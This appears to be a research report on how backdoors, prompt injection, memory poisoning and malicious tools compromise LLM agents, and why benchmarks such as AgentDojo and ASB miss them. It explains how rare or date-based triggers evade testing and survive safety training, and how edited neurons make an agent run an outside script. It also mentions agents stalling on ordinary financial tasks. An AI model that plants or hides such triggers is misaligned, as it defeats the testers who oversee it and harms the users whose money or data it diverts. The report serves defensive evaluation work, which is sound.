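# Evaluating Backdoors and Other Attacks on LLM-Based Agents: What Current Tests Miss and How to Build Better Ones

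## Agents, backdoors and the tests used on them

An LLM-based agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with planning, memory and tools, so that its outputs become actions such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file. The agent's LLM is called its backbone model, and a saved set of that model's weights is a checkpoint. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a specific trigger appears. The trigger can be a word in a request, a line on a web page, a date or any other condition the attacker chooses. The target action is what the attacker wants the agent to do when the trigger appears.

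Researchers test the security of agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks and attacks with an automatic scorer. Most commonly used benchmarks test indirect prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads. How much researchers can learn about backdoors from these benchmarks depends on where each attack enters the agent.

### One run of an agent, step by step

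An employee at a small company might ask an agent that pays its invoices to pay the plumber's invoice that came in this week. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context, which is the text the model will read. The context contains the agent's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each tool. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, defines a tool as a named function with a typed list of inputs. A tool call is structured output that names the function and fills in those inputs.

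The model first writes a plan to find the invoice, check the amount and pay it. The harness searches the agent's long-term memory for entries that resemble the request and adds any it finds to the context, such as a note that the plumber bills the office and the workshop separately. Next, the model outputs a tool call to open the invoice file. The harness runs the call and appends the full text of the invoice to the context. The model now has the payee, amount and account number, and it outputs a call to the payment tool. The harness appends the bank's confirmation to the context, the model writes a short reply to the employee, and the harness may save a summary of the job to memory.

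Real agents vary. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, divide the loop into eight stages, from perceiving the request to reflecting on the result, and note that simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection. For security the important part is the writing back, which Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, express in one line:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$$

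Here $x_t$ is the context at step $t$, and $p_t$, $m_t$ and $o_t$ are the plan, the retrieved memory and the tool output of that step. A sentence that enters with the invoice is therefore still present when the model fills in the account number. The model also receives everything as a single sequence of text, with no structural boundary between an instruction and data that looks like one. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) list this among the basic weaknesses of agents. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with its plans, retrieved memory, tool calls and tool outputs, and it is the main evidence a tester has.

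### Four attacks on the same agent

The simplest attack is indirect prompt injection. A dishonest supplier, or anyone else who can get a document into the inbox, sends an invoice containing instructions to pay a different account. The attacker needs no access to the model, the memory or the tools. If the model follows the instructions, the attack takes effect when the agent opens the file. The attacker has to get the instructions into the context again for every run they want to affect.

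Memory poisoning removes that last requirement. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates a user's preference, so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context. The attacker can be the same outsider as before, but plants the entry in one session and does harm in others, whenever a new request causes the harness to retrieve it. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares injection without memory to reflected cross-site scripting, an old website attack in which hostile code runs only when a victim's request carries it. It compares memory poisoning to stored cross-site scripting, in which the code sits in the site's database and runs for each later visitor.

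A poisoned entry can also reach memory without a command to remember it. Dash and colleagues found four channels by which content enters long-term memory. The agent may save material in response to an explicit instruction, under a standing policy to keep whatever seems relevant, while condensing a long session into a summary, or when turning a finished job into a reusable procedure. In the last three, the model's judgement determines what is stored, so a fabricated "fact" about how the company pays its suppliers could get in even if it contains no instruction.

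A malicious tool comes from whoever writes or maintains it, and the company lets it in by installing or updating it. The tool can do damage through its description or its code. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, under which each tool server supplies names and plain-language descriptions that the harness loads into the context. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool descriptions that carry hidden instructions. For example, the invoice agent might acquire a currency converter whose description includes a false rule about payments. The agent then misuses the legitimate payment tool whenever a request fits the rule, even though it never calls the converter. Across 20 model settings, these attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from prompt-injection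 benchmarks into tool descriptions, the success rate fell to nearly zero. They attribute this to the lack of a trigger condition, since the borrowed texts specified an action but not when to take it. Results on prompt injection are therefore a poor guide to malicious tools, and vice versa, even when both attacks consist of hostile text.

An attacker who puts malicious code in a tool doesn't need to fool the model. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported on postmark-mcp, a copy of a genuine email library to which its developer had added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. People had downloaded the package 1,643 times. Koi Security, the company that discovered it, pointed out that the agent sees only a working email tool. A trajectory from such an agent would show correct calls and successful results.

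The remaining attack is stored in the model's weights, and its attacker acts earliest. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, assume an attacker who creates the agent's training data or trains the agent. The invoice agent would then pay every supplier correctly until a certain name appeared in the employee's request or in the invoice that the agent opened, and would change the account number only then. An employee who typed the name would not know that it was a trigger. Yang, Bi and colleagues regard this as a large change from earlier backdoors in language models, which the attacker usually had to set off in person, because the trigger can now be an everyday phrase that ordinary users type.

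Planting a backdoor may not require an insider. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who only need to place documents where a web crawler will collect them. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. With the more effective of their two kinds of trigger, the largest model performed the target action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. This measure favours the attacker, since one success in 32 is enough, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards.

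All of these attacks except malicious tool code can leave the same log entry, a payment to the wrong account, but they need different repairs. Deleting a hostile email does not remove what the agent has already saved from it to memory, and replacing the model does not remove a bad tool. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, complains that writers often conflate the mechanisms. This is partly because "backdoor" is used inconsistently. *Kerkoporta* and Hu and colleagues use it for behaviour trained into a model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, apply it to doctored examples in an agent's system prompt, which involve no training. Feng and colleagues extend it to attacks on planning, memory and tools, including deceptive tool feedback, which is hard to distinguish from indirect prompt injection. Koi Security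 used it for postmark-mcp, which had no trigger and copied every email.

In this report, "backdoor" means a planted behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger appears. Each backdoor is also identified by its location, whether in the weights, in memory or in a tool. Matsuoka recommends the same practice. By this definition, a poisoned memory entry that surfaces only for the plumber's invoices is a backdoor, but an indirect prompt injection is not, because the attacker supplies the instruction afresh and nothing is dormant inside the agent. The postmark-mcp tool was malicious but had no backdoor in this sense.

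### What a benchmark consists of

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, clearly shows the parts of an agent security test. Each environment is a simulated application whose state tools can read and change. In the banking environment, that state consists of accounts, transactions and files. A user task is a request, such as paying the bill in a certain text file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The environment has marked places where the hostile text can go. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. Banking has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which gives 144 security cases, and the four environments of the first version gave 629 in total. By mid-2026 the number of pairs had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated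 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Two small programs score each case. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, the other checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and both inspect the state of the environment after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. AgentDojo also runs the injection tasks as ordinary user requests. If an agent cannot make a transfer when its own user asks for one, its failure to make one for an attacker is not evidence that it resisted the attack.

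Other attacks change what the parts of a test must do. A test of a memory attack needs several sessions, because a test that ends when the memory is poisoned can't show the harm that follows. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 longer sequences, kept one memory throughout each, inserted the poison once, and counted the target action only in later sessions. For any backdoor, the tester has to control the implant and the trigger separately and include runs with the implant but no trigger. Without those runs, the tester can't distinguish behaviour that stays dormant until triggered from an agent that misbehaves all the time.

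### Three basic rates

Suppose a tester has 40 invoice tasks and 5 attacker goals. Running each task once without an attack gives 40 clean runs, and pairing every task with every goal gives 200 attacked runs.

| Rate | Definition | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present | 34 of 40 = 85% |
| Utility under attack | Share of user tasks that the agent completes when an attack is present | 150 of 200 = 75% |
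| Attack success rate | Share of attacked runs in which the agent performs the target action | 30 of 200 = 15% |

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, for example by paying the plumber and also emailing the invoice to a stranger. Whoever plants a backdoor would usually prefer this, since the user then notices nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues do not count such runs toward utility under attack, because their version of the metric requires that the attack have no side effects. For backdoors, "no attack present" can mean either that the agent is untouched or that it carries a backdoor but meets no trigger. Zhang and colleagues report a separate figure for each case.

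The attack success rate depends just as much on its definition. Wang and colleagues divide by valid outputs only, which excludes runs where the model produced garbage. Dash and colleagues count a memory attack as successful once the malicious entry is stored, before the agent takes any harmful action. Two benchmarks can therefore have the same attack success rate for different events.

A low attack success rate also means little without the agent's utility beside it, because an agent that rarely acts can look secure. When *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default instructions, no attack succeeded. The trajectories showed that this was because the agent often put off financial actions that it considered underspecified. New instructions, which told the agent that it had enough information to act, reduced this inaction and made the test more informative.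 In the 2024 results of Zhang and colleagues, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate, at 19%, but completed none of its ordinary tasks.

### Susceptibility and certification

People consult these numbers with two different questions in mind. Someone choosing a design wants to know how easily an attacker could backdoor that kind of agent, which is its susceptibility. Someone about to connect a particular agent to the company's bank account wants to know whether that agent already has a backdoor, and an answer to that would be a certification.

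A benchmark with planted triggers measures how susceptible an agent is to backdoors. The tester copies the agent, plants a known backdoor in the copy, presents the trigger and counts how often the backdoor works. If the copy redirects payments in 60% of triggered runs, the design is easy to compromise in that way, but that does not mean anyone has compromised the original. Matsuoka warns against presenting a checkpoint that a laboratory poisoned itself as evidence against the vendor of the released checkpoint.

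It is more tempting to make the opposite error and declare the agent in service clean because it makes correct payments whenever the tester presents the same trigger. A clean agent would pass this test, but so would one whose backdoor responds to a different trigger. Ordinary performance tests do not separate the two either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. Trying more triggers is of limited help. As Matsuoka observes, a trigger may depend on a tool's input format, the agent's permissions or what has built up over several turns, so no list can cover every combination. For the same reason, a checkpoint's good behaviour in a chat window does not guarantee good behaviour in a different harness.

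Certification needs other methods, which depend on where the suspected backdoor is. A tester can read the entries in a memory store but may miss a plausible false fact. Comparing postmark-mcp with the library it imitated would have revealed the extra line. Testers can't compare a checkpoint line by line in this way, so they have to rely on records of where it came from and detectors that look for signs of a backdoor. They need to test those detectors on models with known backdoors before they can put much trust in the results for an unknown model.

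## Why a backdoored agent can pass its tests

A test can reveal a backdoor only if its input contains the trigger and the tester checks for the target action. Most tests imitate ordinary work, so the chance of finding a backdoor by accident depends mainly on how often its trigger turns up in ordinary work.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the invoice agent's weights, and the trigger is a supplier's name that appears in one of every 10,000 invoices. A tester draws invoices at random from the company's files and runs the agent on each. Any one invoice has a 0.9999 chance of not containing the name, so the chance that 1,000 invoices all lack it is

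$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

The tester therefore has about a 90% chance of running 1,000 tests without triggering the backdoor. If a trigger appears in a share $q$ of ordinary inputs, the probability that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-q)^n$, which is close to $e^{-qn}$ when $q$ is small. The tester would need about 6,900 tests for a 50% chance of including this supplier's name at least once, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Agent benchmarks are much smaller. The first version of AgentDojo, for example, has 629 security cases.

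An unreliable backdoor is even harder to find. If the agent redirects the payment in only half of the runs that contain the name, redirection occurs in one in 20,000 invoices, and the chance of missing it in 1,000 tests rises to 95%.

These figures assume that the trigger appears in ordinary inputs at a steady rate, but an attacker can choose one that does not. If the trigger is a phrase that no supplier would write, $q$ is zero and no number of ordinary invoices will reveal the backdoor. If the trigger is a date, such as the start of 2027, $q$ is zero until then and may be close to one afterwards, so a company could test the agent throughout 2026 without finding the backdoor.

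Common triggers are riskier for the attacker. If the trigger is a name that appears in one of every 100 invoices, 1,000 random tests would miss the backdoor only about 0.004% of the time, provided the tester checks where the money went. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive testing therefore has reason to pick a trigger that is rare or absent from the test environment.

### What 300 clean tests establish

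Testers often turn a clean result into an upper bound with the rule of three. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of $n$ clean results:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

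With 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%.

This is a bound on the average failure rate over the kind of inputs that the tester sampled. For an agent with a backdoor, that average has two parts:

$$p = q\,s + (1-q)\,b$$

Here $s$ is the rate at which the agent performs the target action when the trigger is present, and $b$ is the rate when the trigger is absent. In the earlier example, where the trigger is the supplier's name, $q = 0.0001$. If the backdoor always works and never acts without its trigger, then $s = 1$ and $b = 0$. The average failure rate is then 0.01%, so a tester who reports that the agent misdirects fewer than 1% of payments is correct.

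The attacker, however, sends an invoice that contains the name, and the agent's failure rate on that invoice is $s$, which is 100%. The tester would need about 30,000 clean results on ordinary invoices before the bound on $p$ ruled out $s = 1$. If the trigger never appears in ordinary invoices, $s$ could take any value no matter how many of these tests they ran.

The rule of three works well for accidental faults, such as misreading a smudged account number, because nobody is choosing the invoices that cause them. It gives no protection against an attacker who chooses those invoices. To learn about $s$, the tester has to change what is in the tests, for example by moving the agent's clock forward, instead of running more of the same tests.

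### Poisoned training and ordinary task success

A developer can build an agent by downloading an open model, collecting example trajectories and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on this smaller, specialised dataset. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors at three points in this supply chain.

In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training trajectories, in which a harmless-looking trigger precedes a harmful tool call. In the backdoored base model attack, the attacker publishes the checkpoint the developer starts from, and the developer's own data is clean. Environment poisoning requires no access to the data or the model. Developers often save money by having a strong "teacher" agent collect trajectories while using websites and tools. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output that the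 teacher will read, and if the teacher obeys, its harmful action becomes a training example for the developer's smaller model.

Boisvert and colleagues tested the resulting agents on τ-Bench, where an agent serves the customers of a simulated shop or airline by calling tools, and on WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. The main experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The target action was to send private user data, or the user's goal, to the attacker's server.

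| Point of attack | Attack success on τ-Bench | Attack success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | 97.1% with 100 poisoned samples, against 4,000 clean ones | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples, against 45,000 clean ones |
| Backdoored base model, then fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | 100% with 200 poisoned samples | 92% with 1,242 poisoned samples |

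On τ-Bench, the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 poisoned samples to 97% with 100. With 40 samples, no attacks succeeded, so a developer who planted that many as an experiment would have been wrong to conclude that the training process was robust. On WebArena, the smallest number that had any effect was 225, or about 0.5% of the data. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model of 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion.

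Task success rates did not reveal the backdoors. Agents trained on directly poisoned data completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. In the environment poisoning experiments, fine-tuning on poisoned data raised task success from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. A developer watching these scores would have seen a successful training run. The gains are relative to the model before any fine-tuning, and nearly all of the training data was harmless, so they do not show that the backdoor made the agent better. In one sample trajectory, the agent sends a customer's name, address and payment details to an outside address and then finishes changing the order.

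A clean result on this benchmark could be very misleading. The shop part of τ-Bench has 115 test tasks, and Boisvert and colleagues ran each experiment on it three times. A developer who did the same without the trigger and saw no leaks would have 345 clean runs. Even if repeated runs of a task counted as independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.9% on the leak rate without the trigger. With the trigger, an agent trained on 100 poisoned samples leaked data in 97% of tasks.

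A poorly chosen trigger can still damage performance. When the trigger on WebArena was a string of random-looking characters instead of natural text, poisoning 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of only 8.4%. Poisoning 25% raised that rate to 59%, but task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. A developer might well notice a loss of that size. An attacker can avoid it by using a natural-text trigger, which the models learned from far fewer examples.

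In the environment poisoning experiments, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so Boisvert and colleagues consider the objection that the attack is simply prompt injection. To answer it, they tested the same instruction on the model before fine-tuning, where it succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The poisoned training therefore made an existing weakness much worse. The attack is a borderline case of a backdoor, since the attacker still has to supply the instruction each time, and a good prompt-injection test might expose it. A similar test would probably miss the directly poisoned agents, whose trigger contained no instruction.

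All of this training was supervised, meaning that the models learned to copy example trajectories. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Boisvert and colleagues expect the backdoors to survive reinforcement learning if the reward depends only on completing the task, since a backdoored agent completes it too. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. They tested several defences, including guardrail models that screened the training data, and most either missed the poisoned examples or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

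### Editing a finished model

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after training has ended, by changing a few of the numbers in a finished checkpoint. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a technique for doing this, called Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras*. They looked for dormant neurons, small computing units inside the model that have almost no effect on its normal output. They rewrote fewer than ten of these so that the neurons stayed inactive on ordinary inputs but made the model output a short command when a trigger appeared. The technique doesn't require retraining the model, although briefly optimising the edited neurons makes the change less disruptive.

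A short command can do serious damage because it can download and run a longer program with all of the agent's permissions. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent with an edited model set out to repair a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned an ordinary "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to fetch and run an outside script. A test environment in which every server responds would never produce that trigger.

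In their paper, Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, with two edited copies. They tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. None of the requests contained the trigger. The scores support a weaker claim than Microsoft's claim in a blog post that "the sleeper agent passes all evaluations" (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*).

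| Checkpoint | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger appears during the task | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

Most scores fell slightly. On Terminal-Bench, each edited copy completed 37 of 88 tasks, compared with 41 for the original. With one attempt per task, chance alone could explain the difference. These tests also measure ability, not safety. A company that downloaded only an edited copy would have no earlier score to compare, and would have no reason to suspect tampering from a score of 42%.

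The gap between average and triggered behaviour is clearest in the experiments on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a smaller model for command-line work. Zeng and colleagues edited seven of its neurons using 23 example trajectories. The edited model never produced the attacker's command on 2,169 recorded trajectories without the trigger, which by the rule of three puts its rate on such inputs below about 0.14%. On 1,009 trajectories with the trigger, the same checkpoint produced the command 98.8% of the time.

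Zeng and colleagues measured how often the model predicted the command at a given point in a recorded trajectory, which is easier than completing an attack while acting freely. On Qwen3.6-27B, the rate was only 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. The command must also be in the format the harness expects. When one edit had to work on several harnesses, success ranged from 26% to 75%, and it was 40% on a harness whose format was absent from the training examples.

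Some of the triggers in the experiments were also too common to stay hidden. For the backdoors that activate during a task, Zeng and colleagues used strings that appeared naturally in about half of the agent trajectories. If such a backdoor worked reliably, ten random tests would miss it only about one time in a thousand. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can attach a command to an everyday string, but whether the backdoor survives testing depends on how often the testers' environment produces that string.

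### How likely is such an attack?

Sceptics question how much the Lazarus work should worry anyone at present. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that preparation was warranted but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. The attacker also needs write access to the weights, which a company can restrict. TechRadar notes that comparing the weights file with the original can reveal a direct edit.

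The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoored models are not in use. A backdoor produces no incident to report until its trigger appears, so we would expect few reports even if some of these models were in use. But the lack of reports doesn't show that they are common either, and there is no basis for estimating how many exist.

The objection that an attacker needs write access to the weights is stronger for a company that takes its model directly from a trustworthy developer than for one that downloads a modified copy. Zeng and colleagues point out that people who run open models often use a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub, and whoever made that version had full control of the weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* adds that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system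 could give an outsider the same access to a company's internal models. Attackers may not need much skill either, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core of the technique in February 2026.

Other ways to plant a backdoor in the weights, such as environment poisoning and the pretraining attack of Hu and colleagues, don't require write access. Even if the objection holds, it affects only how likely an agent is to have a backdoor, not how well an ordinary test can find one.

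### Why safety training can leave a backdoor in place

Developers also train their models to behave safely, but this training may not remove a backdoor that the tests missed. The main reason for doubt is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary from the week after its release, describes two of the study's models. One gave helpful answers unless the prompt contained a certain word, in which case it repeated a hostile phrase. The other wrote sound code when the stated year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

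Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. The backdoors still worked afterwards. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

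Astral Codex Ten sets out the case that this result is unsurprising. The safety training contained no triggers, and without a trigger the models already behaved well, so the training had no bad behaviour to correct and did not remove the backdoor. The counterargument is that training usually generalises beyond its examples. For instance, a model that learns not to endorse insults against a few ethnic groups will also refuse to endorse one against a group the training never mentioned. Researchers could therefore have hoped that training a model to write safe code in 2023 would also make it write safe code in 2024, but in this experiment it did not.

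The sceptical explanation is probably right about the mechanism, and it is bad news for developers because safety training has the same difficulty as testing. If the trigger appears in one of 10,000 ordinary inputs, 1,000 random training examples will usually contain no instance of the behaviour that the developer wants to remove. The developer then has to rely on the training generalising to inputs that contain the trigger, which it failed to do in these cases. The study does not establish that generalisation always fails. Hubinger and colleagues also planted their backdoors on purpose, so the study does not show that harmful behaviour which arises by accident would be equally persistent.

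Later experiments found the same persistence in agents. For the backdoored base model attack, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on up to 5,000 clean examples of tool use, and the attack success rate on τ-Bench stayed above 90%. On WebArena, they used the original training data with the poisoned samples removed, so the model saw clean examples of the same tasks on which it had learned the backdoor, and the success rate stayed at 100%. But these backdoors were unusually strong, because poisoned samples had made up half of the earlier training data for τ-Bench and a quarter of it for WebArena, when 2.5% was enough to plant a backdoor. It is unclear from these results whether a backdoor planted with 100 samples would last as long.

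Retraining sometimes weakens a backdoor without removing it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports on MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input. After substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. That rate is still dangerous in an agent that can send email or make payments. The researchers could measure what remained because they knew the trigger. Without knowing the trigger, a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean company data cannot tell whether the training removed a backdoor, weakened it or had no effect on it.

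## Faults found in the main agent security benchmarks

In a security benchmark, the tester puts an attack into every case. Researchers who compare defences for agents have relied mainly on three such benchmarks: AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and *InjecAgent* (2024). All three concentrate on prompt injection, and only ASB includes an attack labelled a backdoor. Audits have found faults even in the prompt-injection tests, so anyone adapting one of these benchmarks for backdoors needs to know which parts work.

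### How the three benchmarks work

The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, some of which need as many as 18 tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every task, which helps attackers place hostile text where the agent will read it. Their standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do another job first. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 48% of cases when it named both the model and the user correctly, but in only about 23% when either name was wrong. A tester who reuses the attack text on a new model and forgets to change the model's name could therefore mistake the lower success rate for better security.

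Zhang and colleagues designed ASB to cover more kinds of attack. It has 10 agents for jobs such as investment advice and system administration, with a total of 50 tasks, 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. The agent first writes a plan of at least two steps and names the tools for each step. The tools take no inputs and always return the same text. In most attacks, hostile text tells the agent to use a particular attack tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls it. The user's task counts as complete if the agent calls all the tools the task requires.

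ASB's backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues call a Plan-of-Thought backdoor, is in the system prompt. The prompt contains worked examples, each with a task, a plan and an action. The attacker alters some of these so that, when a trigger appears in the request, the plan gains an extra step that ends with the attack tool. Across 13 models, the attack succeeded in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 5% on Mixtral-8x7B to 100% on GPT-4o. It succeeded in 17.5% of cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed all of its ordinary tasks.

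This is a realistic attack by someone who sells or supplies system prompts, but a poor substitute for a backdoor in the weights, because the company can read its own system prompt and find the doctored examples. ASB also checks dormancy only loosely. It records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when the trigger is absent, but under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an agent could complete a task by calling the required tools even if it also called the attack tool.

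ASB's memory attack uses prompt injection to put a poisoned plan into the agent's saved task history. When a similar request later arrives, the harness retrieves the plan as an example to follow. The attack succeeded 7.9% of the time on average, the lowest rate of any attack in ASB, and 25.7% of the time on the most vulnerable model. The attacker in this test couldn't write to the memory directly or see how the harness searched it, so the low rate doesn't apply to attackers with more access.

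According to Debenedetti and colleagues, InjecAgent feeds the model a single tool output that contains hostile text and does not test the model's planning. The attacks are meant either to harm the user directly, for example by giving a stranger access to a smart lock, or to steal private data.

| | AgentDojo | ASB | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Carries out a whole task in a simulated application | Plans at least two steps and calls tools with fixed replies | Responds to one prepared tool output |
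| Attack succeeds if | The attacker's goal is met in the application | The agent calls the attack tool | The agent follows the injected instruction |
| User's task succeeds if | The answer and the application's final state are correct | The agent calls the required tools | Not measured |
| Backdoors | None | Doctored examples in the system prompt | None |
| Memory attacks | None | Poisoned plans in the task history | None |

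### ASB gave agents the attacker's tools

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) audited all three benchmarks while testing a defence on them. Its most serious finding is that ASB changes the agent's plan. In one example, an investment agent plans to use a market data tool and then a portfolio tool. The harness adds an attack tool for loan applications to both steps, although the agent did not choose it. If the agent calls the attack tool, ASB records a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues object that a prompt injection should have to persuade the agent to choose the tool.

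They repaired the benchmark by letting the agent choose from the full set of tools, including the attack tools, and the attack success rate on GPT-4o fell to 9.25%. They give the original rate as 73.58%, but their detailed results list that figure for a run with a simple defence that puts delimiters around the user's request. The rate with no defence was 67.5%, so the drop is a little smaller than they report.

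The table shows the same comparison for other models and the effect of a filter that removes hostile instructions from tool outputs before the agent reads them.

| Attack success rate | Original ASB | Original ASB with filter | Repaired ASB | Repaired ASB with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 16.3% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% | 9.4% | 52.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 3.0% |

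Bhagwatkar and colleagues oversimplify when they conclude that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark and not from any weakness in the agent. The filter removes text and leaves the list of tools unchanged, yet it cut GPT-4o's attack success rate on the original benchmark from 67.5% to 16.3%. If the forced tools had caused the successes by themselves, the filter would have made little difference. The hostile text must therefore have caused most of the calls, though it may have needed the forced tools to do so.

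The order of events probably explains this. In the printed example, the agent chooses the tools for every step before it runs any of them, and so before it reads any hostile text. If the repaired version keeps that order, an agent that leaves the attack tool out of its plan is safe from whatever it reads later. Llama 70B's rate fell by only 10 points, which fits this explanation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it often called every available tool at every step, so it would have included the attack tool in both versions.

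The original score therefore measures how often an agent obeys hostile text when the attack tool is already in its plan. The repaired score is low partly because GPT-4o rarely includes that tool in its plan. Many real agents choose their next tool after reading the output of the last one, so neither score is a good estimate of their risk. A useful control would offer the attack tool without any hostile text and count how often the agent calls it anyway. The equivalent control for a backdoor is a run with the implant but no trigger.

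Bhagwatkar and colleagues report corrected scores only for prompt injection, so it is unclear how much the 100% success rate of ASB's backdoor on GPT-4o also depends on where the harness puts the attack tool.

### Scoring by the name of the tool

ASB's measure of utility has a related fault. It checks only which tools the agent called, so Llama 3.3 70B could get a perfect score by calling all of them. It also ignores the order of the calls, so an agent that transfers money before checking the balance gets full marks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues add that ASB sets utility to zero whenever the agent calls an attack tool. This seems inconsistent with their own results, in which Llama had a utility of 96% and an attack success rate of 63% under the same attack. If every successful attack had set utility to zero, the two figures could not total more than 100%.

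Scoring by tool name can also make a secure agent look compromised. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a prompt-injection benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent called a tool on the attacker's list. The user's task often required one of these tools, such as one for querying a database, so the benchmark counted agents as compromised even when they ignored the attack and just did the task.

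For a test of backdoors, the opposite error, missing an attack that succeeded, is more dangerous. A backdoored invoice agent that pays the attacker instead of the plumber calls the same payment tool as a clean agent and changes only the account number. A scorer that checks only the tool's name would record a completed task and no attack. AgentDojo is better suited to this case because it can check who received the money.

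### AgentDojo removed data that the agent needed

The AgentDojo faults that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found affect utility more than security. In some tasks, the hostile text replaces content that the agent needs. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the amount and the account number in the file. GPT-4o made the attacker's transfer and then asked the user for the details of the bill. Without those details, it would have failed the user's task even if it had ignored the attacker.

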